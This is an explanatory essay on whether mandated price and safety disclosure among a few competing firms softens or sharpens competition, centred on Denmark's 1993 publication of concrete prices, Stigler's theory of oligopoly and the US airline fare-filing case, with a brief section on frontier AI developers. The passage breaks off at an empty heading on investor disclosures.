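# Mandated transparency among a few competing firms: does it soften competition or sharpen it?

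## Who learns what when a few firms must disclose?

Mandated transparency is a legal duty on firms to publish information, such as their prices, what their products contain, their finances and how they manage risk. Food labels, energy ratings on appliances and the accounts of listed companies are all examples. Governments usually impose these duties to help people outside the firm, mostly customers and investors, make better decisions. The effect is harder to predict when only a few firms supply the market, because each has good reason to read what the others publish.

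In an oligopoly, or concentrated market, a few firms make most of the sales and each watches the others. A wheat farmer can ignore what the farm next door charges because neither farm can move the price, but a firm with three rivals has to consider what they will do before it changes anything. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note by the OECD Secretariat, argues that firms in a concentrated market put more weight on predicting their rivals, so information that makes rivals easier to predict can shift prices and output more than it would in a market of hundreds.

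### Two petrol stations

Two petrol stations face each other across a main road, both selling at 150 pence a litre. If one owner cut his price to 147, he would draw drivers from the other station for an hour or two. But the other owner can read his sign from her till and would match the cut, leaving both stations with about the same sales as before and three pence less on every litre. Each owner can foresee this, so neither cuts the price, though they have never spoken. This is tacit coordination, in which rivals hold back from competing without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate.

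Suppose instead that the two owners meet and agree to charge 150 pence. This is explicit collusion, in which rivals agree to limit competition, and competition law forbids it. In the United States, a person who knowingly joins a price-fixing agreement can go to prison for up to ten years. Drivers pay 150 pence either way, and an outsider can't tell from the two signs whether the owners made an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, addresses a similar question in its public guidance. If all the petrol stations in an area raise prices together, they may have agreed to do so, or each may be responding independently to more expensive crude oil. The price increases may be illegal if there is evidence that the operators talked and settled on a common plan.

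Economists often use "collusion" for firms keeping prices high, with or without an explicit agreement. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, do so deliberately because firms need certain information about each other to keep prices high in either case. This is awkward for the law, which punishes meeting to agree on prices.

Tacit coordination happens in real markets. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied the prices of every petrol station in one urban market over 15 years. Partway through, over about three years, the dominant firms moved the whole market to higher margins by leading price changes and experimenting until certain prices became focal points, meaning prices that everyone recognises as the obvious ones to settle on. One market cannot show how common this is, but the firms in this one learned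 to coordinate gradually, by watching each other.

If there were no signs, one station might sell mostly to haulage companies at privately negotiated discounts. When a haulier left the other station, the owner there would not know whether her rival had undercut her or the haulier simply had less work that month. The discount might stay profitable for weeks before she was sure enough to respond, so it would be much more tempting to offer. Seller-side transparency, which is how quickly and exactly firms can see what their rivals do, would be lower. A roadside sign provides both this and buyer-side transparency, which is how easily customers can compare what firms offer.

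### The case for making firms publish

The classical argument for disclosure starts from customers who do not know what is on offer and must spend time and petrol to find out. Overgaard and Møllgaard summarise a line of theory from the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which some buyers know every price and others must search. Buyers who decide that searching isn't worth it stay with the seller they know, and that seller can charge them well above cost. The same good then sells at different prices in the same town. Adding sellers may not help, since a longer list of places to check can make a buyer less inclined to start. At least in the model, making prices easy to compare solves the problem, because customers leave the expensive sellers and firms have to compete for them.

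British policy on petrol follows this argument closely. *Driving better road fuel prices for consumers* (2025), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, recounts that the CMA's 2023 study found competition between petrol retailers weaker than it should be. The CMA recommended a statutory open-data scheme so that drivers could find the cheapest forecourt and retailers would have to compete harder for their custom. The government accepted. Since 2 February 2026, the rules set out in *Fuel Finder* have required every trader to report a price change within 30 minutes, and drivers can see the prices in mapping and comparison apps. The government's factsheet, *Fuel Finder for drivers*, estimates that the scheme will save a household with a car an average of £40 a year.

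Disclosure helps investors and potential entrants as well as customers. Financial reports help investors move money away from firms that use it badly, and a company thinking of entering a market can see where the profits are. Overgaard and Møllgaard spend most of their paper on the dangers of shared information, but they also warn against taking their reservations too far, since markets cannot work without some public knowledge of prices.

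Petrol station managers can install the same price app as drivers. Two stations across the road from each other learn nothing new from it, because they could already read each other's signs. But for a station on the far side of town, or a head office that sets prices at hundreds of sites, a register updated every half hour may be much better than sending someone out to look. The OECD Secretariat notes that governments aim mandated disclosure at consumers or investors, but that rivals also get the information as soon as it is released and may use it to coordinate. The standard warning is Denmark, where the competition authority published the prices individual concrete producers charged, hoping to help buyers, and prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent.

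A legal mandate can serve rivals better than anything they could arrange among themselves. Firms that swap price figures privately have a motive to lie, reporting a high price while they keep undercutting their rivals. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that the ideal arrangement for the firms might be a government agency that makes everyone publish transaction prices (what customers actually paid after discounts) and prosecutes false reports.

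### What a rival can do with each kind of information

The discussion so far has covered the disclosure of prices, mostly current ones. The tradeoff between informing buyers and informing rivals looks different for other information a law might make firms disclose.

Firms can use the prices their rivals have already charged to check whether those rivals have kept to the going rate or begun to undercut it, though these prices become less useful for this as they age. Customers may find past prices less useful than legislators suppose. The FTC's *Amendments to the Minnesota Government Data Practices Act* (2015), a staff letter about a state law that would make contracts between health plans and hospitals public, notes that patients typically learn what their care cost when the bill arrives, which is too late to choose. Patients need to know what they themselves would pay for future care, but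 a competing hospital can make good use of the prices other patients recently paid.

Disclosed plans also help rivals coordinate, because firms must settle on a common price before they can hold to it. There are usually many candidates, and an announced increase helps them converge on one. Much depends on whether the firm can withdraw the announcement. If it must honour the stated price, customers can plan around it, and the firm loses sales when nobody follows. If it can withdraw the announcement the next day, it risks nothing, and competitors can use a series of such announcements to negotiate in public. Overgaard and Møllgaard would ban private exchanges of plans about future prices and output but generally allow public ones, especially where they commit the firm to supply.

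Disclosing product quality seems less likely to soften competition than disclosing prices. Buyers gain most when they could not have checked the facts themselves, as with the nutrients in a packaged meal or the electricity a refrigerator will use. A rival can read the energy label too, but it cannot quickly match a more efficient refrigerator because it has to redesign its own. The threat of quick retaliation that kept both petrol stations at 150 pence is therefore weak here. The OECD Secretariat adds that when products differ, a firm learns less about its own best move from a rival's disclosure.

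Research progress is a harder case because firms race to get results first. News that a competitor is close to a result might make a laboratory hurry, persuade it to give up, or show it which approach works and save it the cost of finding out. The price theory does not settle which effect to expect. Still, the FTC lists research and development plans, along with prices, costs and capacity, among the topics that may bring scrutiny when competitors discuss them.

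The OECD Secretariat groups safety with logistics and technical standards, as information that generally carries lower risk to competition so long as it has no connection to the things on which firms coordinate. How a concrete plant stores its chemicals, for example, has little to do with how it wins customers. But where safeguards are expensive or delay a product by months, firms can compete by cutting them, and so have the same reason to watch rivals' safeguards as their prices. Coordination on safeguards could also be less harmful than coordination on prices. Builders pay more when concrete producers avoid undercutting each other, but when firms avoid undercutting each other's safeguards, the people whom the safeguards protect may be better off, and lawmakers might want to encourage it.

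### Consumer protection and antitrust

Consumer-protection agencies usually treat easy access to prices and product facts as a precondition of real competition, while antitrust (competition law) officials usually suspect that information passing between competitors will help those firms avoid competing. Both views have a basis in sound economics.

Overgaard and Møllgaard attribute much of the disagreement to the time span each group has in mind. A consumer advocate tends to think of a buyer comparing offers at a single moment. The advocate also assumes, usually without saying so, that the firms already know each other's offers, so publication informs only buyers. Overgaard and Møllgaard call this assumption heroic. An antitrust official thinks of the same few firms competing month after month. Rivals then have time to respond to a price cut, and firms keep cutting prices partly because they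 are unsure what the others are doing.

The two groups are also often talking about different information. Consumer agencies mean retail prices, product characteristics and warranty terms, which firms give to the public. Antitrust officials mean prices, output, capacity, customer names and investment plans, which pass between firms and may never reach a customer. Both groups can therefore be right about the information they mean. Overgaard and Møllgaard conclude that an authority should ask who receives the information and when, whether it concerns the past or the future, and whether the firm can revise it. Their ideal is a market in which customers and potential entrants know everything and the existing firms know nothing about each other. They admit that this is a caricature, because it is hard to change what one side of the market sees without changing what the other side sees.

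That admission matters especially for mandated publication, because buyers and rival firms use the same register. Even on its own, better information for buyers can have a drawback. If customers can easily spot a cheaper offer, a firm can easily win them, but its rivals can win them back just as easily, so perhaps no firm bothers to try. Overgaard and Møllgaard report theoretical work in which, with about two to five firms, full transparency for buyers may not be what makes coordination hardest. They also report a consensus in applied work that improving buyers' information helps competition on balance, provided that firms' information about each other does not improve too. Publication tends to violate that condition. In 2007 they described systematic evidence on the whole matter as scant, so their reconciliation is more useful as a list of questions to ask than as a prediction for any given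 market.

The FTC has to apply both ways of thinking, as it did in its Minnesota letter. The staff favoured giving patients cost and quality information before treatment. They opposed making negotiated contracts public, because hospitals that knew each other's rates would have less reason to bid low for a place in a health plan's network, and because Minnesota's hospital markets were already highly concentrated. The state's own study had similarly expected little benefit and a substantial risk to competition. The staff conceded that evidence on such disclosures in health care was limited, and relied on studies of other industries.

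### Frontier AI developers

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and they follow one another closely. How concentrated the wider AI industry will become is still disputed; an OECD conference devoted a session to the question, citing the concentration of data and computing power. Legislators have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety information, such as the rules that determine which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. This information is meant for governments, researchers and the public, but rivals will read it too, probably with the help of their own AI products, since the OECD Secretariat expects large language models to make it cheaper to turn regulatory filings into competitive intelligence. One prediction is that disclosure will help developers hold each other to their safeguards, because a company that can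 see its rivals testing carefully has less reason to fear that its own care will make it lose the lead. The opposite prediction is that companies will race harder, because they will learn from the same documents how capable their rivals' models are and how soon the next ones may come, or that a competitor has loosened its rules.

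## What happened when Denmark published concrete prices?

Danish officials decided in 1993 to publish concrete prices, expecting this to sharpen competition. They suspected that builders were paying too much because few of them knew what others paid. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) argues that prices rose because the published figures helped producers stop undercutting each other. Its evidence is a small set of numbers that the officials collected.

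### The law and the industry

Denmark's Competition Act of 1990 aimed to promote competition through "the largest possible transparency of competitive conditions" and measures against restraints on trade. Unlike American and European law, it banned no type of agreement or conduct outright. The Competition Council, which enforced it, judged each case on its merits and could then order a firm to stop. When the Council suspected that dominant firms were colluding, or charging some customers more than others, it usually responded by making the market more transparent. The competition bill of 1988–89, printed in Folketingstidende, the Danish parliament's official record, required the Council to conduct and publish studies that would further transparency. Firms would see each study before publication and could have their comments printed with it.

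Lawmakers seem to have given little thought to rivals reading the same studies. Albæk and colleagues report that the 1986 government white paper that led to the Act had a long chapter on the benefits of transparency and mentioned no drawbacks. Yet economists had been writing since the 1960s that colluding firms need to see each other's real prices.

Ready-mixed concrete is cement, gravel, sand and water that a plant mixes and delivers by lorry. The load hardens in about two hours, so plants rarely deliver further than about twenty miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but a builder could typically choose between fewer than five. Only Unicon, whose owner was the sole Danish cement maker, and the smaller 4K had plants across the country. Local independents ran the rest. Unicon had 37% of national sales in 1987 and 43% two years later, mostly because it had bought the third-largest producer. But within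 20 km of a plant, the largest firm had on average about 70% of the market, and many of these areas had only one seller.

Concrete of a given strength is much the same whoever makes it, so producers competed mainly on price. Each had a public list price that seldom changed, and gave individual customers confidential discounts. In the Council's sample period, the discounts averaged 25 to 26% for a weak grade of concrete and 27 to 31% for a stronger one. The largest was 38%, in the Aarhus area. Unicon and 4K had almost identical list prices in each region. These were typically the highest, but the two firms also gave the largest discounts, so a builder who compared list prices would have learned very little about who was cheap.

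According to Overgaard and Møllgaard, the Council had heard rumours of large confidential discounts and worried that customers who did not get them were paying too much. But Albæk and colleagues see secret discounts as a normal, perhaps essential, part of competition among a few firms, because a firm is tempted to undercut its rivals when they cannot see its prices, as a petrol station without a sign would be.

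### What the Council published

In October 1993 the Council decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants and print them in its newsletter roughly every quarter. Seven of the plants were in and around Copenhagen, six in and around Aarhus and five in Northern Jutland. The Council chose two grades of concrete, one that builders use for the foundations of family houses and a stronger one that they typically use for staircases. For each plant it published the list price, the average price customers had paid in the sample month, and the average of the five lowest prices. The figures were usually about three months old when they came out.

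The Unicon and 4K plants in Aarhus stood about 2 km apart. Suppose that in January 1994 the 4K manager lost an order to Unicon. He knew Unicon's list price. The builder might have told him that Unicon had offered 35% off, but builders who want a discount have reason to exaggerate. When the Council released the January figures on 8 April, he could look up the average price of Unicon's five cheapest sales that month of the grade the builder had ordered.

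Before the Council published prices, the producers had no comparable source of them. Their trade association told Albæk and colleagues that members did not report their concrete prices to it. The economists suspect that if they had, members would have been tempted to lie, as in any private exchange of prices, and the Council would have objected.

### What happened to prices

According to the Council's figures, the average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994 and then roughly levelled off. Over the first three quarters of that year, consumer prices rose by 1.9%, wholesale prices by 1.6% and the prices of imported raw materials by 1.1%, while the cost of building homes hardly changed.

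The 19% price rise is only loosely a national average, because it largely reflects prices in the city of Aarhus. Albæk and colleagues weighted each plant by its turnover, which gave the six plants in the Aarhus region about 70% of the weight, including about 60% for the four that served the city.

At those four plants, the lowest prices were roughly flat from January to April 1994 and the averages rose a little. Between April and July prices rose by 20 to 25%, and they stayed near the new level afterwards. The timing fits the newsletter's publication dates quite well. The January figures came out on 8 April, so they could have only partly affected April's invoices, some of which came from earlier contracts. The April figures came out on 5 July, so each firm's July prices could reflect two quarters of reliable information about discounts that had been secret.

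Prices also converged. Early on, the four plants' prices differed by as much as 30% around their mean. By the last figures, the differences had fallen to 2 to 4% for both grades. The lowest prices rose towards the averages, which means the producers had given up their largest discounts. I would expect a building boom or more expensive cement to raise everyone's prices, but neither would obviously make competing firms charge the same.

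Builders could also read the newsletter, and the Council had hoped they would use it to demand the lowest price on offer. Overgaard and Møllgaard suggest sellers reacted to the information before buyers did. Like the hospital prices in Minnesota, the figures were also less useful to buyers than to rival sellers, because no plant had to sell at January's prices in April.

Prices rose much less in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland than around Aarhus. Albæk and colleagues explain this by the local markets. The Council sampled only half of the plants in the Copenhagen region, so a producer there still could not see what many of its rivals charged. In thinly populated Northern Jutland, none of the sampled plants were close neighbours. Some may have been the only seller in their area, and discounts in the region were smaller to begin with. Around Aarhus, the published plants together had a market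 share close to 100%. This pattern fits the idea that publication mattered most where it exposed nearly all of a small group of competitors. But the economists offered this explanation after seeing the prices, and with only three regions, almost any difference between them could be made to fit the price pattern.

### Other explanations

Construction was recovering, which might have pushed prices up even if the Council had published nothing. A severe recession in Danish building had bottomed out in the summer of 1993. Construction employment rose 17.6% from February to November 1994, though only 4.4% after seasonal adjustment. Output of ready-mixed concrete was almost 20% higher in 1994 than in 1993.

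Higher demand raises prices sharply when producers lack the capacity to meet it, but Albæk and colleagues found little sign of such a shortage. Output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when producers made over 50% more concrete than in 1994, they used about 41% of their plant capacity and about 62% of their lorry capacity. If capacity had not changed since, they used less than 30% of their plant capacity and not much more than 40% of their lorry capacity in 1994. These are annual averages, and spare capacity would have been smaller in a busy week in June, but the larger firms could have brought in lorries from other regions.

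Costs do not explain the rise either. Wages and energy prices barely changed from 1993 to 1994, and the price of cement, the most important ingredient, fell. The fall in cement prices is also evidence against a boom, because Denmark's only cement maker faced weak competition from imports and would have been well placed to raise its price if demand for concrete had surged.

A construction boom confined to Aarhus could still have explained the price rise. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard's *Supplementary Materials for "Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?"* (1997) compares building in the county with building nationwide. In the second quarter of 1994, when concrete prices in Aarhus jumped, builders started 23% more floor space there than in the first quarter, compared with 75% more in Denmark as a whole. Over the full year, the increase on 1993 was under 4% in Aarhus and about 18% nationally.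 Unemployment among construction workers did fall slightly more in Aarhus than nationally, by 41% compared with 37%, but the local slump had been somewhat deeper. These figures don't seem to explain why concrete in the city became a quarter more expensive in three months.

### Weak points in the study

The study has no prices from before January 1994. The Council held some but refused to share them, saying it had not collected them for publication. The gap matters because January 1994 may have been an unusual month. Building had only just begun to recover, and producers may have been fighting over the little work there was. If a price war happened to end on its own that spring, the charts would look much the same. Publication could have helped to end such a war, but the study cannot separate its effect from a recovery in prices that would have happened anyway.

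Albæk and colleagues also had no prices from regions where the Council published nothing, and did not know whether any existed. They had no figures for each firm's costs or capacity, and their seven readings per plant, from January 1994 to November 1995, were too few for much statistical testing. They acknowledge that a larger or better data set would have made their argument more convincing. They also cite studies of American railways in support, where grain freight rates rose after Congress made contract terms public.

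The prices published for Aarhus covered three independent sellers and left out at least one other. According to the 1997 article, two of the four plants in the Council's sample had the same owner, and another competitor near Aarhus was not in the sample. Overgaard and Møllgaard wrote in 2007 that only four firms were active around the city and that the Council reported prices for all of them. The missing competitor was probably small, given the others' combined share, but because its prices weren't published, it should have made it harder to keep prices up. One of the jointly owned plants was also 40 km from the city, farther than concrete is normally delivered. The cleanest evidence is from Unicon and 4K, close neighbours whose prices rose together by about 25% within a few quarters.

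Later accounts are more confident than the original. In 1997 the three economists wrote that a business upturn and capacity limits seemed to explain little of the price rise. In a 2005 version of their survey, Overgaard and Møllgaard wrote that an upturn or rising costs "can be ruled out". Prices rose 15 to 20% within a year according to the 1997 article, but in under six months according to the 2005 and 2007 versions. Neither version added new price data. There seems to be no published re-analysis that uses the Council's older prices, so the case still rests on the 1997 article.

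### Did the discounts move to other grades?

The Council published prices for only two of the many grades of concrete. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard also found that the average value of a cubic metre of all Danish ready-mixed concrete did not rise in step with the prices of the published grades. Their 1997 working paper, an earlier version of the article, reports that the prices of various unpublished grades moved in line with the general price level, which was rising by 1 or 2% a year.

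The economists take this as evidence for their explanation. The same plants made the other grades from the same cement and sold them in the same recovering market. If demand or costs had driven prices up, prices for the other grades should have risen too, but only the grades whose prices rivals could see became more expensive.

The same fact has a less worrying possible explanation. A builder needs several kinds of concrete for a house. Suppose Unicon used to give him 30% off all of them. Once 4K could see what he paid for foundation concrete, Unicon could charge him more for it and offset the increase with a lower price on a grade that the Council did not sample. The published price would rise and the largest visible discounts would vanish, but his total bill might hardly change, and the firms would still be competing on prices that were not published.

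If firms had shifted their discounts to the unpublished grades on a large scale, those grades should have become cheaper, but according to the working paper they kept pace with other prices. This is evidence against a large shift, but not against a modest one. If the unpublished grades made up most of a builder's order, a discount of a few per cent on them could offset a steep rise on the two published grades, and such a small discount is hard to detect in an average. The figure for all concrete is not much help because it includes parts of the country where the Council published nothing, and it changes when builders buy a different mix of weak and strong concrete. Invoices for whole orders around Aarhus would settle the matter. Without them, there is fairly good evidence that the two published grades became more expensive, but weaker evidence that Aarhus builders paid much more for concrete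 overall.

Discounts could also have disappeared for a reason unrelated to rivals. In *Countervailing Power and Price Transparency*, Hviid and Møllgaard (2006) model a manufacturer that sells to both well-informed and poorly informed firms. They find that making prices public distorts the terms the informed buyers get and does not fully correct the terms the others get. A concrete producer might stop giving a large contractor 38% off once small builders can see the discount and ask for the same. This could explain the loss of the largest discounts, but it does less to explain why separate firms ended up charging almost the same price.

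### How the scheme ended

The Council last published concrete prices in April 1996, covering prices from November 1995. It kept collecting figures from Unicon and 4K without releasing them, and in December 1996 it formally decided to stop publishing. Its stated reason was that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together since January 1994, but "solely by an increase in the actual price".

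A builder with a 30% discount on a list price of 600 kroner a cubic metre pays 420 kroner. If the list price stays the same but the price he actually pays rises by 19%, he pays about 500 kroner, and his discount shrinks to about 17%. The list price is now a much better guide to what he pays, but he pays 80 kroner more per cubic metre. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that ending large individual discounts was an implicit goal of the policy, and by that measure it succeeded.

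Konkurrencestyrelsen's *Konkurrenceredegørelse 2004* (2004), the Danish competition authority's annual report, describes transparency as one of the main principles of Danish competition law until 1998, on the view that competition works better the more buyers know. The new law, which parliament passed on 30 May 1997, instead prohibited anticompetitive agreements, as American and European law did, and gave transparency a smaller role.

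The authority still used greater transparency to strengthen competition, as it did when the mortgage lenders Nykredit and Totalkredit merged in 2003. But it also acted against arrangements that gave producers more information about each other, including reporting offices in the building trades in 1999. Some critics complained that its practice was unclear, and others that it still saw only the benefits of transparency. The authority replied in 2004 that the effect depends on the market, and listed the factors it would consider. Publication is most likely to harm competition where there are few firms, entry is expensive, products are alike and demand is predictable. Aggregated or old figures are safer than detailed current ones, and publishing what firms already know about each other is normally harmless.

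The concrete market around Aarhus had few sellers and nearly identical products, and new firms rarely entered. The producers already knew each other's list prices, so publishing those alone would probably have changed little. Prices jumped after the Council's first two releases, even though the figures were three months old, which should have made them safer by the authority's later standard. In 2019 the authority's successor, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, used the case as an example in its guide to price signalling, *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed*.

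## How can seeing rivals' moves help firms avoid competing?

The Danish concrete producers gave up their largest discounts within months of being able to see each other's. Thirty years earlier, *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) had explained why firms in their position might do so. Stigler assumed that firms in a concentrated market would like to act as a single monopolist, because that would earn them the most in total, and he wanted to explain why they often fail. Each firm can earn even more by secretly undercutting the others while they keep their prices up, so coordination works only if the firms can catch whoever cheats. Stigler concluded that catching cheaters is mainly a problem of information.

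### Secret price cuts

In Stigler's account, the main difficulty in stopping a price cut is finding out about it, because once rivals know, they match the cut and the firm that made it gains nothing. If rivals find out slowly, or only some of the time, the firms have to settle for a price not much above the competitive one, so that each has less to gain by cheating.

A discount is easier to keep secret if only a few customers get it. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. A firm that offers it to a single supermarket chain has a 99% chance of keeping it secret. If the firm offers it to 100 corner shops, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 63%, and with 1,000 shops it is over 99.9%. Stigler therefore expected firms to keep prices up for small buyers even while cutting them for big ones.

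Asking customers what they paid doesn't help a firm much, because buyers invent offers to get a better price and soon learn that revealing a real discount makes it disappear. So a firm usually has to judge from its own lost sales whether someone is undercutting it. Stigler calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could take from a rival before the losses looked unlikely to be chance. With two sellers and 20 customers, 95% of whom normally stay with their supplier, the price-cutter could take about 7% of a seller's average sales. With 400 customers it could take only 1.5%, because chance gains and losses even out over many customers.

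Unlike most customers, governments often open sealed bids in public and announce who offered what. Stigler thought nothing could be better for detecting price cuts, and he expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices fully and truthfully. He expected it to work badly where buyers keep changing, such as in construction, because a firm that loses the bid for a one-off office building can't tell whether the winner cut its price. The Danish concrete producers also sold to builders, but the Council's newsletter gave them something close to a public bid opening for private customers.

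### When does it pay to hold back?

Later economists modelled Stigler's idea as a game that the same firms play repeatedly. Overgaard and Møllgaard set out a simple version. Suppose two concrete producers each earn 10 a quarter when both hold back from competing. If one deviates from this coordinated behaviour by giving a secret discount, it earns 16 that quarter. If both compete, they earn 4 each.

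The model assumes that both firms hold back until one deviates, and then compete permanently. The temptation, T, is what a firm gains in one quarter by deviating, 16 − 10 = 6. The loss from breakdown, A, is what the firm gives up in each quarter after coordination collapses, 10 − 4 = 6.

Whether a single gain is worth a long series of losses depends on how much the firm cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this as a number between 0 and 1. At a δ of 0.9, a krone of profit next quarter is worth 0.9 kroner now. It is lower when interest rates are high, or when the firm may not be around to collect the profit. Losing A in every later quarter costs the firm δA + δ²A + δ³A and so on, which adds up to δA/(1 − δ). Holding back pays if this cost is at least as large as T. Rearranging gives the condition

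δ ≥ T/(T + A)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight firms must put on future profit for coordination to hold. In the example it is 6/(6 + 6) = 0.50.

So far we have assumed that each firm learns at the end of the quarter what the other has done. Suppose instead that discovery takes s quarters longer. The deviating firm then collects the extra 6 for s + 1 quarters before its rival responds, and the critical discount factor rises to the (s + 1)th root of T/(T + A). With a lag of one quarter, this is the square root of 0.50, or 0.71.

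Rivals may also miss a deviation altogether. If they have a chance i of noticing it in any quarter, the expected loss falls from A to iA, and the critical discount factor becomes T/(T + iA). If i is 50%, this is 6/(6 + 3) = 0.67. The table adds two more cases.

| How rivals learn of a deviation | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| Always, at the end of the same quarter | 0.50 |
| 50% chance each quarter | 0.67 |
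| Always, one quarter late | 0.71 |
| Always, two quarters late | 0.79 |
| 10% chance each quarter | 0.91 |

Firms that always discover a price cut two quarters late can be better able to coordinate than firms with a 10% chance of discovering it at once. This may be why the Danish figures could help firms coordinate even though they were three months old. Before the newsletter, a producer could hear of a rival's discount quickly from a builder, but had little reason to believe the builder.

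Firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one, because undercutting a lower price is less profitable. Better information can therefore raise prices part of the way to the monopoly level. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that the model also applies if firms are choosing their advertising, production capacity or research effort instead of prices.

Taken literally, though, the condition is too easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the quarterly discount factor is about 0.98. The two producers in the example could then keep prices up even if they had only a 3% chance each quarter of noticing a deviation, or took seven years to notice one. Yet Stigler found that many cartel agreements had collapsed because of secret price cuts. He added that this record is biased, since successful conspiracies are less likely to come to light, but cartels would hardly collapse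 so often if meeting the condition were enough. The model leaves out that real firms may punish a rival who has done nothing wrong, and that they have to settle on a price before they can defend it.

### Telling a cheat from a bad month

When a producer loses orders, a rival may be cutting prices, or builders may be starting fewer houses. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing dice with someone who may have loaded the die. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 will lose at least 20 about one time in twelve with a fair die, so 20 losses could easily be bad luck. Losing 400 rounds in 1,000, when 300 losses are expected, would be very strong evidence of cheating. But a firm that waits for that much evidence gives a cheating rival plenty of time to keep cutting prices.

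Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled how firms might coordinate when they can't see how much their rivals produce. All the firms see the market price, but it depends on demand as well as output, and none of them observes demand directly. A low price could mean that a firm has produced too much or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore follow a rule that if the price falls below a certain level, they all compete for a fixed time and then go back to limiting output.

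Under this rule, price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. The firms might all suspect that weak demand caused the low prices, but they have to start a price war anyway. If they excused low prices whenever demand could be the cause, any of them could overproduce and blame demand. Customers get low prices during these wars, and the firms lose part of what they gained by coordinating. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that Green and Porter had the early American railway industry in mind.

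Published figures on individual firms remove much of this confusion. Firms can see when nobody has cut prices, so they can get through a slump without a price war. When a firm does cheat, the others can direct the punishment at that firm. Prices can therefore rise on average even if the figures never reveal any cheating. If the Aarhus producers were in a price war in January 1994, the newsletter could have ended it in this way.

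For this to work, the firms have to believe the figures, so voluntary reports are of little use. Members of some cartels have inspected each other's accounts, but Stigler thought even this gave only limited assurance. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe a much stronger check, proposed in the 1990s by the shipping lines that carried about 70% of container traffic between northern Europe and the United States. An enforcement body would have access to all of a member's relevant documents and the power to inspect its property. It could fine a line up to $150,000 for breaching the price agreement, and up to $250,000 for repeatedly refusing access. The European Commission prohibited the arrangement in 1998. A European court later annulled the Commission's fine on the lines because they had openly notified the agreement, but it accepted that the agreement conflicted with competition law.

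A government that collects invoice prices by law and punishes false returns provides much of what these lines wanted, and no firm has to pay for it or risk prosecution for organising it. A ban on firms exchanging prices won't help if an official publication prints the same prices.

Chile's wholesale egg producers published their list prices in the country's main newspaper every Monday until October 2018, when the newspaper stopped printing them on the competition authority's instructions. The producers kept sending out list prices by email, telephone and the internet, but at different times and less openly. *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete?* (Cussen and Montero, 2024) finds that list prices then fell by 15%, and the prices negotiated by large buyers such as supermarket chains fell by 4%.

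Coordination would explain this, because when list prices are public, producers can spot a deviation before they start bargaining with the supermarkets. But Cussen and Montero show that prices could also have fallen if the producers had been competing all along. A producer that publicly commits to charging corner shops a high price can negotiate a higher price with the supermarkets, because the supermarkets know that their smaller competitors will be paying more too. It loses this advantage when the list is no longer public. Cussen and Montero conclude that an authority would find it hard to tell from prices alone which explanation is right. Under either explanation, customers paid more while the list was public.

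### Checking the past and announcing the future

Data on past prices help firms defend a common price, while announcements of planned prices help them choose one, especially if a firm can withdraw its plan. The best-known example is the American airline industry around 1990. Airlines sent their fares to their jointly owned Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which passed them on every weekday to the other airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. In December 1992 the government sued ATP and eight airlines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes how the airlines allegedly used the system to negotiate. The airlines settled without admitting anything, so no court tested these claims at trial.

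An airline could file a fare with a first ticket date, the day it would go on sale. To raise fares on a group of routes, an airline could file the higher fares with a first ticket date, say, two weeks away and keep selling at the old price. Other airlines could file the same increase, or suggest a different amount or different routes. If some had not agreed as the date approached, the first airline postponed it. The new fares went on sale only when all the significant competitors had filed them for the same day, so no airline lost passengers while they negotiated.

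Airlines could also give a fare a last ticket date, after which it would no longer be available, and a footnote code that competitors could see. The Department described how an airline could use these to get rid of a rival's discount. If Airline A offered a cheap fare on a route that mattered to Airline B, B would file a similar fare on one of A's most profitable routes, set it to expire in a few days, and mark it with a code that it used for nothing else. If A then put the same expiry date on its own discount, both fares disappeared and prices on both routes went back up.

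The codes mattered because a fare cut meant as punishment looks the same as one meant to win customers. Without the codes, A might have thought B's cheap fare was an attempt to win customers and cut its own fares again, as in Green and Porter's accidental price wars. The Department also thought the airlines would have found it hard to agree without such tools, because they had different costs and wanted high fares on different routes, usually to and from their own hubs. Linking routes let an airline accept an increase it disliked on one route in return for one it wanted on another.

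The dates were of little use to passengers because airlines changed them too often for them to be a good guide to when a fare would end. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and never saw the codes, while the airlines had software that sorted every filing each day. Overgaard and Møllgaard report that one series of proposals raised discount fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes, and that a single airline gained an estimated $7 million a month from it. Investigators put the total overcharge from 1988 to 1992 at up to $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994).

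The settlements banned first ticket dates and restricted last ticket dates, but let airlines go on publishing the fares they were currently selling. This took away the airlines' means of negotiating, but they could still check each other's current fares, which passengers also needed to see to buy tickets. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared the parts of the market that the case was more and less likely to affect. Fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. She concluded that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion. The airlines may have found other ways to signal, or they may have no longer needed to because they had learned which fares their rivals would accept. In 2004 the government asked the court to consider holding American Airlines in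 contempt, and the two sides settled within weeks (*U.S. v. American Airlines*, 2004). Justice Department lawyers raised the concern again at the trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit Airlines, where they described airlines posting price changes on the shared system and cancelling them almost immediately, according to Air Freight News.

### What companies tell their investors

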